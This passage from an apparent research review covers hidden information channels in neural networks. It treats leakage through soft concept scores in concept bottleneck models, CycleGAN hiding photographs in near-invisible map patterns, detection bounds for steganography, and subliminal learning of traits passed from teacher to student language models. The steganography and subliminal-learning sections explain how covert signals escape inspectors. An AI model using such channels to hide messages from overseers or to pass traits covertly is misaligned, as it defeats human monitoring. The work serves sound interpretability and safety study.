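Browne chose the probabilities by hand, so the example is not evidence of what training tends to produce. Ordinary training gives components little incentive to use parity, because if passing a fact along lowers the loss, a single output can carry it more simply and with better resistance to noise. That could change if designers penalised each output's leak separately, because a joint code would avoid the penalty.

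Some evidence shows that training spreads information across units. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the units in a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. They recorded the strength of each head's output as language models wrote 100-token answers, then estimated the synergistic information that persisted over time for every pair of heads. Synergy dominated in the middle layers. Saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training showed that this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding it to randomly chosen heads or to the most redundant ones.

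These models evidently rely on information spread over several heads. But the measurements are of the heads' own activity over time, not of a fact that one component was supposed to keep from another, and a head in a highly synergistic pair may still reveal a lot by itself. The analysis also covers only pairs, as Riedl and Rosas point out. It could completely miss a code like Browne's, in which every pair of outputs looks random.

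## Concept bottleneck models: an interface that carries more than its labels

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts its answer from them. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 so that people could check and correct a model's reasoning at this intermediate step. The concept layer is an unusually good place to study leakage because its designers state what each number in it should mean.

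### From photograph to concepts to species

The usual example is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Models trained on it typically use 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the bird has a black crown. An encoder *g* turns the photograph *x* into one score per concept, and a classifier *f* predicts the species from the scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

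A birdwatcher who sees that the encoder has missed a black crown can overwrite the score for that concept, and the classifier then makes a new prediction. Researchers call this an intervention.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) explains that models differ in what the classifier receives. A hard model gives it a 0 or a 1 for each concept, while a soft model gives it the estimated probability that the concept is present, such as 0.61. Some models pass a logit, the logarithm of the odds, which can be any number. Concept embedding models pass a list of numbers for each concept.

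Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits. The 112 hard concepts can carry up to 112 bits, and 112 soft ones stored as 32-bit numbers can carry up to 3,584. Even the hard interface could therefore transmit the species in a code unrelated to the concept labels. The main obstacle is the training loss, which penalises wrong concept values. A hard model has to get some concepts wrong to send extra information, while a soft model can keep every concept on the right side of 0.5 and encode the information in the remaining digits.

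### The difference between 0.61 and 0.63

Suppose two equally common species match on all 112 concepts and differ only in leg colour, which is not one of the concepts. Both have black crowns, but the photographs are blurred, so the best estimate of the probability that the crown is black is always 0.62. The encoder outputs 0.63 if the legs are yellow and 0.61 if they are grey.

The two scores mean almost the same thing about the crown, and both round to 1. But a classifier can place a steep threshold between them. The function σ(500(*ĉ* − 0.62)), where σ is the usual S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, gives 0.993 for the first score and 0.007 for the second. The crown score now carries a full bit of information about the species that is unrelated to the crown.

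Joint training strongly rewards such a code. It minimises a weighted sum of the task loss and the concept loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

Moving the score by 0.01 in either direction raises the concept loss by about 0.0003 bit per photograph, while knowing the leg colour can lower the task loss by a whole bit. The leak can therefore reduce the total loss for any concept-loss weight λ below roughly 3,000. In experiments reported in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), training often failed once λ rose above about 10, so raising the weight is not a practical way to prevent leaks this small.

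The leak also spoils corrections. If a birdwatcher confirms that the crown is black and sets the score to 1, the classifier receives a score above 0.62 and always chooses the yellow-legged species. Its accuracy on these two species falls from nearly 100% to 50%, even though the correction was right. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode that in its score for, say, tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

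Hard models limit how much a small change in a concept score can affect the prediction. Those that Park describes set each concept to 1 with its estimated probability and to 0 otherwise, and average the classifier's predictions over the possible combinations. Moving one score from 0.61 to 0.63 changes that concept from 0 to 1 in 2% of cases, so it can shift the predicted probability of a species by at most 2 percentage points.

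### Which part can adapt to the other

There are three standard ways to train these models, and they differ in which part can adjust to the other:

| Training | Encoder learns from | Classifier learns from | What can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | True concept labels | Neither part |
| Sequential | True concept labels | The finished encoder's scores | The classifier |
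| Joint | Concept labels and the final answer | The encoder's scores, as both train | Both parts |

An independently trained classifier sees only 0s and 1s during training, so it cannot learn that scores of 0.61 and 0.63 go with different species. Sequential training lets the classifier learn this, but the encoder is already fixed and cannot adapt its scores to help the classifier. Only joint training allows the encoder and classifier to develop a shared code, because both are still learning.

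### The experiments of 2021

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained models and suggested training the encoder without reference to the task. Later that year, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this does not prevent leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues' simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and gave no information about the answer. They trained the encoder first, then the classifier. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the classifier should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

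This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score also reflects where the image lies among all the images. The scores for "4" and "5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The encoder had not been trained to signal this information, but the classifier used it anyway, much as Lampson's receiving program could exploit a file lock that existed for other reasons.

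Meaningless concepts worked too. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as the side on which an image fell. The task was again odd or even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. Averaged over ten runs, the accuracies were:

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
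| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that saw all 784 pixels reached 99%. The 100 soft concepts therefore carried most of the relevant information in the image, even though the concepts were meaningless. The hard column shows that even a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no answers can distinguish images fairly well. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's concepts are relevant to its task.

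How much information leaks also depends on engineering details. In a test on a small artificial dataset, with the same concepts and task throughout, a classifier was right 74.5% of the time when it received the true concepts and 95.9% when it received an encoder's soft scores. Squeezing those scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered its accuracy to 89.5%.

Joint training also led an encoder to spread a missing concept over the scores for other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three random numbers for each example and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of the first two numbers only. Those signs settle the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third number. The true concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and leave half a bit of uncertainty on average. Yet the jointly trained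 model was right more than 90% of the time whenever λ was 0.1 or less. Each of its two scores partly predicted the sign of the third number, although all three numbers were independent.

Adding a third, unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't reliably help. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the unit captured the missing sign inconsistently from run to run and sometimes carried information about the other two. They also tested concept whitening, which removes correlations between concept representations, although uncorrelated variables can still share a lot of information. The whitened model passed the method's own purity checks, which reduce each representation to a single number. But the classifier received the full representations, and any one of them was enough to predict all of the concepts.

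### Similar codes in separate training runs

An exploratory experiment on the bird photographs looked at how jointly trained models encode the extra information, using labels that people had given to individual photographs. Many studies instead give every bird of a species the same concepts, which lets a model recognise the species first and then infer the concepts from the species. On this harder version, sequentially trained models identified about 40% of birds and jointly trained ones about 70%. When the classifiers received the true concept labels instead of predicted ones, accuracy fell to about 30% for sequential models and 15% for joint ones. Most of the joint models' advantage evidently came from something other than the concepts as people understand them.

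The experimenter then connected the encoder from one joint run to the classifier from another. Accuracy hardly changed, so the two runs, though trained separately, had learned nearly the same way to encode extra information in the concept scores. This seems to be because both started from the same network, already trained on a large set of general photographs. Models trained from scratch did not share a code. Runs were also less compatible the more their values of λ differed.

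The extra information went mainly into low-entropy concepts, those that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. A concept that is true of 1% of birds has an entropy of only 0.08 bit, so its score can carry little information about the concept itself and has plenty of room for other information. An inspector with limited time might start with these concepts, even though they seem the least interesting.

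A sequentially trained classifier became more accurate when it received scores from a jointly trained encoder, even though it had never been trained on such scores. Evidently, an encoder can convey much of the leaked information in a form that an existing classifier can already use, by changing when it marks concepts as present. Freezing the classifier would therefore not guarantee that leakage stops.

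### Measuring the leak

The most direct measure compares the soft scores with the 0s and 1s they round to. If *b* is the rounded version of all the scores *ĉ*, the extra information about the answer is

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid b) = H(y\mid b) - H(y\mid \hat{c})$$

For the two species with different legs, this is 1 bit, because the two are equally likely given the rounded concepts and the soft scores identify which one it is.

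This measure also counts the encoder's uncertainty about a concept. Suppose a black crown distinguishes two species, and the encoder gives half the birds a score of 0.6 and the rest 0.9, both accurate probabilities. Both scores round to 1, but 0.9 is stronger evidence for the black-crowned species. The formula gives 0.09 bit, although the scores contain only an estimate of whether the crown is black. The measure is also hard to estimate for 112 scores together.

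Parisini and colleagues use the true concept as the standard instead. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

It is positive when the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. In the example of honest uncertainty it is zero, as it should be. A companion score, for interconcept leakage, asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

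$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ S(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - S(c_i,c_j)\big), \qquad S(u,v) = \frac{I(u;v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

Here *S* is mutual information scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Researchers usually report each score as an average over all the concepts or pairs.

These scores can detect leakage that ordinary accuracy figures miss. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on an artificial dataset, one passing probabilities and the other passing logits. Both models got over 99% of concepts and about 99% of final answers right. The researchers then gave each model's classifier the true concepts. The probability model's classifier did as well as one trained on true concepts from the start, while the logit model's fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, which trains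 small networks to predict one concept from another's score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero in the soft models.

The averages can still hide a leak. On a dataset with only the two leg-colour species, the crown score has a CTL of 1, the maximum. If the other 111 concepts don't leak, the average is 0.009. The individual concept scores would reveal the problem, and Parisini and colleagues recommend looking at them before making corrections.

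Even examining the scores individually could miss a joint code. The encoder might set the crown score to 0.61 or 0.63 according to some irrelevant detail of the photograph, then give the belly score the same final digit if the legs are yellow and the other digit if they are grey. Neither score alone would carry information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL would both be zero. Together, the two scores would identify the species, as in Browne's example. The conditional measure would detect the full bit because it uses all the scores at once.

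A model can also get a low CTL score by not using its concepts. Hybrid models add unlabelled numbers to the concept layer as extra inputs to the classifier. If the classifier relied entirely on these numbers, the concept scores could carry no extra information about the answer, and CTL would be zero. A score near zero therefore shows that individual labelled concepts carry little extra information about the answer, but not that the answer depends on them.

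### Does the classifier use what leaks?

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested what classifiers rely on by changing the scores they receive. The classifiers had to tell apart two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. The researchers generated the robots themselves, so they knew which body parts determined the type.

In one version of the task, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplied the concept labels. A concept bottleneck model was right about 72% of the time. When the experimenters replaced every uncertain concept prediction with its label in the dataset, accuracy dropped to about 54%, barely better than guessing. They then tried rounding the model's own predictions to 0 or 1. This didn't change which concepts the model predicted were present, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the classifier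 had relied on information in the scores beyond the concept values. Corrections also lowered accuracy on two real datasets.

Rounding is an imperfect test because a classifier trained on scores such as 0.61 may do badly with 0s and 1s partly because it has never seen them. Shuffling avoids this problem. The tester takes photographs whose scores round to the same pattern of 0s and 1s and randomly swaps their complete sets of scores. The classifier still receives realistic scores that round to the same pattern, but any extra information in them now comes from a different bird. If accuracy falls, the classifier was using more than the 0s and 1s, though some of that extra information could be legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. The test needs many photographs with matching patterns, so it works best with short lists of concepts.

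Changing the concepts can also expose a bypass. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based model that predicts the answer using an encoding of the image itself until someone intervenes. With CLIP's labels, its accuracy fell from 84% before any intervention to 66% after a single concept was open to correction. Almost any correct label would have had this effect, because correcting a concept forces the model to rely on its concepts.

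### Short lists of concepts

Leakage has most to contribute when the concepts leave out something important. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared hard and soft models on three sets of photographs, along with an ordinary network that had no concept layer:

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
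| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On CUB the concepts describe the species well, and soft models gain almost nothing. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes, and many classes have the same parts. Even a classifier given the true concepts was right only about 12% of the time. The soft models' other 60 points of accuracy must have come from information not in the concept labels.

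The hard models lacked relevant facts rather than capacity, since forty yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish about a trillion classes. The soft models conveyed the missing information while predicting 98–99% of concepts correctly, so an inspector who checked only the concepts would have found almost nothing wrong. Alshami and colleagues also measured CTL, which was close to zero for hard models on all three datasets and higher for soft ones, especially on the two with coarse concepts.

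With a fuller list of concepts, giving up soft scores reduces accuracy only slightly. Park found hard models within 1.4 percentage points of soft ones on CUB and on two sets of everyday objects, which used 143 and 892 concepts. Park's hard model learns which concepts tend to occur together, so correcting one updates the others. It identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary soft model. After five corrections it reached 96.9%, while a standard hard model reached 76.8%.

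### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from how people train these models. The concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

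Their remedy borrows the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000 for keeping what a signal reveals about one chosen variable and discarding the rest. For a score *z* and its concept *c*, the quantity to minimise is

$$I(z;x\mid c)$$

This is how much the score still reveals about the photograph once the concept is known. If it is zero, two birds with black crowns get crown scores from the same distribution, whatever their legs look like.

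Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss to reduce this quantity. For each concept, the penalty compares the distribution of scores for a photograph with the distribution expected from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, this in effect pulls the score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with some random noise added. Any variation in scores among photographs with the same label raises the loss.

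The remedy should also make corrections work better. An ordinary soft model has no natural value for "definitely present", since the corresponding logit is infinite. Researchers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the encoder's scores, but that value may carry other meanings for the classifier. In the new design, the value for "present" is +3. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models leak less and respond better to corrections than the alternatives.

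Tests by Alshami and colleagues suggest that the penalty doesn't always work. On CUB, the new model had the highest task accuracy of the concept models, at 74%, but it predicted only 72% of concepts correctly, compared with 95–96% for the others. On PartImageNet, its task accuracy was 72%. The true concepts allow only 12%, and a model whose scores carried only the 40 concepts could hardly have done much better, so the scores must also have carried a good deal of other information.

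Small deviations in many scores could account for this. If a score differs from its target by about half the size of the noise, it can carry at most 0.16 bit of extra information. Forty such scores could together carry up to 6.4 bits, and identifying one of 158 classes takes only 7.3 bits. A stronger penalty would reduce the deviations, but if it removed them entirely, accuracy on PartImageNet would fall to the level of the hard models.

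### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from that collapse. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can think of every relevant concept in advance. A model confined to such a list will often be too inaccurate to use, so Espinosa Zarlenga wants to allow leakage and control where it goes.

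The proposal divides each concept's representation into a part that an intervention overwrites, *C̄ᵢ*, and a remainder, *Rᵢ*. The leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition is that the remainders together supply all the information about the answer that is in the image but not in the concepts. In the example with three random numbers, this information is the missing half-bit. The second condition is that whatever concept *i* adds to the other concepts must be in the part that an intervention changes. The leg colour inside the crown score violates this condition, because correcting the crown score also erases the leg colour.

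To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss that measures the classifier's errors after someone has set every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The term directly rewards the first condition. Espinosa Zarlenga expects the second to follow because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. The classifier can read a corrected concept where the correction appears, so a second copy elsewhere would be redundant. In a supporting experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss but used interventions to set some of its internal units during training. Those units came to predict the corresponding concepts fairly well, and the network responded to corrections.

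The main comparison used CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model, trained with the new term, had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 concept scores. It identified 73.3% of birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. The two models predicted concepts about equally well. The hybrid model also stayed ahead when users corrected its concepts, while some leaky models trained without the new term barely improved.

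Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the models' weights, which determine how much each input counts towards each species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid model's five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent model, compared with 4.5 between two independent models trained from different random starts. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the hybrid model uses concepts in much the same way as a model that people consider interpretable.

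An inspector could learn from the five largest weights which concepts matter most, but not why the model chose one species over another with the same concepts. Five hundred small weights can add up to a large influence, and the hybrid model's 26-point lead shows that information from outside the 22 concept labels often decided the answer.

The word "benign" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the first condition requires everything in the image that helps predict the answer, including misleading shortcuts. If most photographs of one species show it over water, the background is useful information under the definition. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general, which is a considerable concession for anyone who added a concept layer to catch them.

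The disagreement is therefore partly about the interface's purpose. A hybrid model trained with the new term is better than a strict one at letting an expert improve an accurate model's answers. But it cannot guarantee that only the listed concepts affect the decision, however well corrections work, because the unlabelled numbers can affect it too.

Leaked information may also stop being useful when conditions change. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with six kinds of feet and tested them on ten. The concept list named the six kinds but not the broader shape, pointy or flat, that determined a robot's type. Three of the designs, including the concept embedding model, passed on information beyond the listed concepts, which could in principle have supplied the missing shape. Even after the experimenters corrected every listed concept, none of the three beat an ordinary network.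 A probe trained on the concept embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar feet were right only 30–90% of the time on unfamiliar ones. The embeddings therefore contained the shape of unfamiliar feet, but in a form the classifier had not learned to use.

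## Jointly trained models that hide signals in permitted output

A model can hide a fact in the last few digits of a concept score. Images and text can hold much more hidden information, and people who check them look mainly at the content. Steganography means hiding a message inside an allowed signal that looks ordinary, and training can produce something similar in neural networks without anyone intending it.

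### What makes a message hard to detect

In steganography, the ordinary signal is called the cover. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, credit Cachin with measuring security by relative entropy. Cachin's 1998 paper compares how likely each possible signal is without a message, *P_C*, and with one, *P_S*:

$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

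If the two distributions are identical, *D* is zero and no detector can do better than guessing. A larger *D* makes detection easier, but a detector that never raises a false alarm will still miss the message with a probability of at least 2^(−*D*).

Suppose ordinary intake models write "March 3" on a quarter of invoices, at random. A sender that uses the two date orders equally often can transmit one bit per invoice, but each invoice adds 0.19 bit to *D*. After 50 invoices, its guaranteed chance of escaping detection is about 0.15%. A sender that writes "March 3" on a quarter of invoices, as ordinary models do, keeps *D* at zero but can transmit at most 0.81 bit per invoice.

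Many senders cannot imitate the cover so closely. Suppose a sender replaces the date order on a small fraction *f* of *n* invoices with hidden bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The message is *fn* bits long, and *D* is about 0.24*f*²*n*. If *D* must stay at 0.1 bit, 10,000 invoices can carry about 65 hidden bits, and 40,000 can carry only about 129. Because the message only doubles in length when the number of invoices quadruples, an inspector who keeps collecting records will eventually catch a sender who transmits at a constant rate.

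An inspector who can see the rest of the record can detect a hidden signal even when each output appears at its usual frequency. In the invoice example, a quarter of the suppliers are new, and the intake model writes "March 3" for exactly those suppliers. The overall mix of dates looks normal, but anyone who compares the dates with the supplier list will find the rule. Steganographers guard against this with a key, which is information that the sender and receiver share and the inspector lacks.

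### Photographs hidden in maps

The best-known case in neural networks involves CycleGAN, a 2017 method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map. Another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training penalises *F* and *G* when the discriminators succeed. Training also penalises them if an image changes on a round trip:

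$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

This cycle loss is meant to make the map show what is in the photograph, with buildings drawn as buildings and roads as roads.

Chu and colleagues noticed that the round trip restored details that the map did not visibly show. One photograph had a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, yet the photograph that *G* made from this map had all the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried.

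Strengthening the local contrast of the generated maps revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank, which a real map lacked. The researchers added random noise to the maps to test whether *G* used this pattern, and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. The change was close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied little from one pixel to the next, had much less effect. *G* was therefore relying mostly on a faint signal at the scale of single pixels. Because these tests changed only the map and measured the effect on *G*'s output, they show that the signal was present and that *G* used it.

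Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code for a tree depended on what surrounded it.

### Why training finds the code

Many photographs can match the same map, differing in details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. A map with only the usual content lacks the information needed to identify the original photograph, but the cycle loss penalises any difference from it. If a roof is equally likely to be black (brightness 0) or white (brightness 1), and the map shows the same grey either way, *G*'s error will average 0.5 per pixel. If *F* makes the grey one level lighter for white roofs, *G* can use that difference to reduce the error to zero,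 with little effect on the discriminator's output.

The two parts of the loss together give *F* the same task as a steganographer. The discriminators push the maps towards the distribution of real maps, and matching that distribution is Cachin's condition for a well-hidden message. The cycle loss rewards *F* for encoding as much of the photograph as possible in the map. A hidden code therefore achieves both things the designers wanted, realistic maps and faithful reconstructions.

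The code stores little information in each pixel, but it can store a lot across the whole image. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. If each value encoded one bit by taking one of two neighbouring levels, the map could carry about 25 kilobytes, which is enough for a good compressed copy of a photograph with the same dimensions.

Chu and colleagues could make *G* produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint, specially computed pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, which suggests that *G* was becoming more sensitive to such signals while *F* learned to send them.

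*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) found the same effect when using CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei from outlines, as training data for software that finds nuclei. Filtering the finest detail out of the generated images suppressed the hidden signal, and the software then did better on two public datasets. *StegoGAN* (2024) translates between image types that don't correspond one to one, so there is always something left over to hide. It deliberately uses the hidden information to improve the translation.

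*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for text. One language model describes another model's hidden state in words, a third model recovers the hidden state from that description, and the describing and recovering models are trained together. A private code in the choice of words would improve the reconstruction score, just as the faint pattern did in the maps. But the score did not collapse when the researchers reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, so the meaning seems to carry much of the information. They acknowledge that this might not hold under stronger training pressure.

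### Learning a preference from numbers

*F* and *G* developed their code together, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, only the receiver adapts. A student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait.

The teacher is usually a language model with an instruction such as "You love owls." Researchers ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, by training it a little further on the remaining answers. In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher's instruction was to love cats, and the student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

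This channel runs between models through training data. The two models never need to run at the same time, and the student keeps the trait after the data is gone. The channel also has ample capacity. Picking one animal from fifty takes fewer than 6 bits, while the 25,800 lists in that experiment could carry over 2.5 million, because ten numbers of up to three digits can carry about 100 bits.

### Shared weights as a key

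Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical reason why the effect should be strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights, or parameters. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, writes it in a form that takes only a few steps. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training then moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction

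$$d \approx \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta^\top d \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers use. It moves the student at least partly toward the teacher unless Δ has no effect on the outputs the student is copying. The argument fails if the models start from different weights, because Δ then no longer describes the difference between them.

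Madl tested this on small networks. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, while the student saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. The student still learned to recognise digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, the angle between the student's first step and Δ predicted its eventual accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95. Students that started from other weights did no better than chance. In a similar experiment, accuracy rose almost in step with the similarity between the student's and teacher's hidden representations, and freezing the student's first layer stopped the transfer.

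Language models turn out to be less strict about the key. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
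|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. Shared weights help transfer greatly but are not necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these results may overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

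The key matters less if the student receives more information. Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But those probabilities include the probability of "bear", even where the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the ten most likely tokens, removing animal names sharply reduced the transfer.

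In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made the weights shared by teacher and student more distinctive by adding random noise to a model and using the same noisy copy for both. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. If the teacher's numbers carried real associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened them. The result suggests that the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights, though Hadley and Gultepe caution that it does not prove this for models without added noise.

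### One direction in the hidden state

The argument from Δ does not quite cover the owl experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's hidden states but not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism that covers it. They measured the average difference the instruction makes to the hidden state. This difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour.

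When they removed this direction from the teacher's hidden state but kept the instruction, the teacher's numbers lost nearly all their effect. When they removed the instruction and added the vector instead, the numbers still passed on the preference. The student's hidden state shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its new preference.

They propose that the vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways specific to its weights. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifts in the numbers. A student with the same weights can predict those numbers better by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Consistent with this, steering the model Qwen with its own vectors helped it predict its teacher's numbers, but steering another model, OLMo, with the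 corresponding vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe found more mixed results in two other models. Students clearly acquired a single direction when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, but not when it came from an instruction. Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since they derived their reference vectors from questions about animals rather than from the biasing instruction. But a steering vector they trained directly on the instructed teachers' numbers failed to reproduce the preference. A single direction may summarize an instruction well in only some models.

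Signals can also pass through the output weights that turn a model's hidden state into words. Each token has its own row of these weights, and related tokens have similar rows. Madl trained teachers to favour a particular token, such as "seven", then excluded that token from everything the student learned to match. In Pythia, the student's probability of producing "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5, because learning the probabilities of "eight" and "nine" also raised it. After Madl edited the row for "seven" so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours' rows, the probability fell below 0.001. An equally large random edit had no effect. This route does not depend on shared initial weights, and people could often guess the trait from the related tokens that remained. The effect was much weaker when students learned from lists of numbers, with the probability reaching only about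 0.017, so it probably isn't the main explanation for the owls.

### The case that it is an artifact

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and strongest in between. Transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

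Feng and colleagues later showed that much of this came from using the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists of numbers, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1, but still only 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference with 500,000 lists, but repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect. They think a student with little freedom, or with too many examples to memorise, has to fit the numbers with a simple change, and that the teacher's bias is such a change. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia.

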